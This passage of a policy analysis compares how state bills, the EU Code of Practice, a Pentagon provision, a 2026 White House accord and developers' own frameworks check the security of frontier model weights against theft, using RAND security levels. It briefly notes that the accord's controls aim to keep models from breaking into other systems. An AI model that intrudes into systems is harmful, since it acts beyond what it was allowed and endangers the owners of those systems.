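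The second check applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would hire an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the department and the developer at the same time on whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have a week to say whether the response is good enough.

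In the example of the thirty readers, the compliance auditor would confirm that there are thirty. The IVO could object that thirty is too many, or that one of them could leave with a copy. This is a substantial improvement on a compliance audit, but the bill judges safeguards by whether they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, not by which attackers they can stop. That test is awkward for theft because a very beneficial model could pass with weak protection, even if better protection would preserve nearly all of the benefits.

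The bill gives IVOs reasons to be honest. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. The department could also order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, much like the repeat checks in Gujarat. But the developer would still choose its IVO, and the bill protects licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

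Neither check has to include a staged attack, but the bill would let officials add one. The department would set minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments, and firms applying for a licence would have to explain their methods. The penalties would be much larger than in Illinois, because each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A 90-day violation could cost $90 million.

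### Europe and the Pentagon

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet this requirement. Companies that don't sign it can show compliance by other means.

A company that signs the safety and security chapter sets a security goal that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a government, roughly RAND's OC3 class. The goal is therefore an outcome requirement, and an assessor can judge the defences against the attackers it names. None of the three state laws requires developers to name the attackers they are defending against.

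The chapter also lists safeguards, including red-teaming. A company can replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective, so it could skip red-teaming if it had a convincing alternative. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine companies for violating the underlying duties. For a company with €10 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fine would be €300 million.

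In the United States, section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI it acquires, including model weights. The Pentagon must apply the framework through contracts, so a developer that does no business with the Pentagon has no duty under this provision.

The act lets the Pentagon build its framework on existing programmes such as CMMC, the certification scheme for contractors. The Pentagon has suspended CMMC's move to outside assessments. Unless it resumes that move or writes a separate rule, it could set detailed requirements for weights but rely solely on developers' own statements that they meet them.

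### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence". Each company agreed to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

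The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The accord refers to cybersecurity but mainly covers how models behave. The controls are meant to monitor what models can do in areas such as hacking and biology, and to make sure they don't break into other systems. The accord does not mention the theft of weights. A company could include weight security in its outside audit, but could also keep the promise without doing so.

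The outside auditor would do a conformity audit, assessing whether the controls are "operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could add a requirement to test the protection of weights. They also said it may make sense to turn the promises into law later.

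### Government tests of models

An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the federal government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before their release, if the developer agrees, according to Newsday (2026). EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) quotes the order's aim of protecting American intellectual property from theft, but examining a model is not the same as auditing the building where its weights are stored.

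Government tests of a model's capabilities indicate how much harm a thief could do with its weights, and so how strong the protection should be, but they do not show how well the developer protects them. A model that testers find is no help to hackers could have a copy on an unprotected server, and a very dangerous model could be held by a developer with excellent defences.

ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president in September to release the framework for these examinations, which the public could not read at the time. The letter describes a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Secrecy about individual results can protect a developer, but it is harder to justify for the general rules. For example, if the government receives copies of the weights, somebody should also check how it stores them, but this is much less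 of a concern if it only sends queries to the developer's systems.

### What developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that links security to what their models can do. The table gives dates because the companies revise these policies often.

| Developer and document | Attacker or level it names | Outside checks | What it has published |
|---|---|---|---|
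| Anthropic, ASL-3 security standard, which it activated in May 2025 | Criminals and other non-state attackers, and some insiders; excludes states that specifically target the company and sophisticated insiders | Its policy at the time expected independent red-teaming and an audit of a sample of controls | Its own report on the safeguards |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | No RAND level; protection increases with the model's capabilities | Regular third-party security audits appear in a list of possible safeguards | Its own descriptions of security in documents about new models |
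| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | No fixed schedule of outside attacks on its defences | Reports mainly about what its models can do |

Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest to compare with RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These levels are targets, so they do not show what Google DeepMind's defences can stop today.

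Anthropic's 2025 standard was the most specific about which attackers it was meant to stop. It resembled RAND's SL3 but excluded the most sophisticated insiders, whereas the attacker class for SL3 includes insiders with real access. A developer might therefore meet Anthropic's standard in full and still fall short of SL3. Anthropic's own account of its protections describes more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval and limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

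Anthropic's expectation of both an audit and independent red-teaming was stronger on paper than anything in the Illinois law. However, the company rewrote its whole policy in February 2026 around published roadmaps and risk reports, so its expectations from 2025 may not all still bind it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident.

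Once the relevant duties apply, California or Illinois can penalise a developer for breaking a security promise in its official framework, which gives these policies more force than they had as voluntary promises. The developer can still change the framework, but in Illinois it must publish any material change and the reason for it within 30 days, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The public would then learn if a developer had weakened its protection, but the law would not necessarily stop the developer from doing so.

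Anthropic and OpenAI also offer customers ordinary security reports (SOC 2 Type 2), though these may not cover the machines that train new models. None of the documents in the table contains an outside tester's finding that a named class of attacker failed to steal the weights.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. The news agency ANI reported the pledges as part of a proposal to control the pace of AI development. The reported terms do not include having the evaluators test how the companies protect their weights.

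Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators, who have significant access, with a larger number of outside auditors, who have more independence but see less. An evaluator who works at a developer for months might hear about a forgotten checkpoint that a visiting auditor would miss. But the evaluator might also become reluctant to embarrass colleagues, and would be another insider a thief could recruit.

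The companies could extend the pledges to weight security by adding people with the right skills and letting them examine the storage systems. These people could usefully start by looking for copies of the weights that the developer's inventory doesn't list, since that task benefits most from their being there for a long time.

### Estimates of present security

There is little public evidence about which security level any developer has reached. One outside estimate comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the future of AI by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025). It puts a fictional leading American developer at about SL2 in late 2025.

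That estimate rests on the authors' judgement of the industry, not on an audit of a developer or an attempt to break into one. The company in the scenario doesn't correspond exactly to any real one. The estimate is also too old to describe the systems of late 2026. Developers have had time to add controls since then, but their models have become more attractive to steal.

Meeting one of the new legal duties would not provide a better estimate of a developer's level of protection. A developer with SL2 protection and one with SL4 could both write an accurate framework, follow it and pass the Illinois audit. Their published summaries might look much the same unless the auditors reported which attackers the defences had been tested against.
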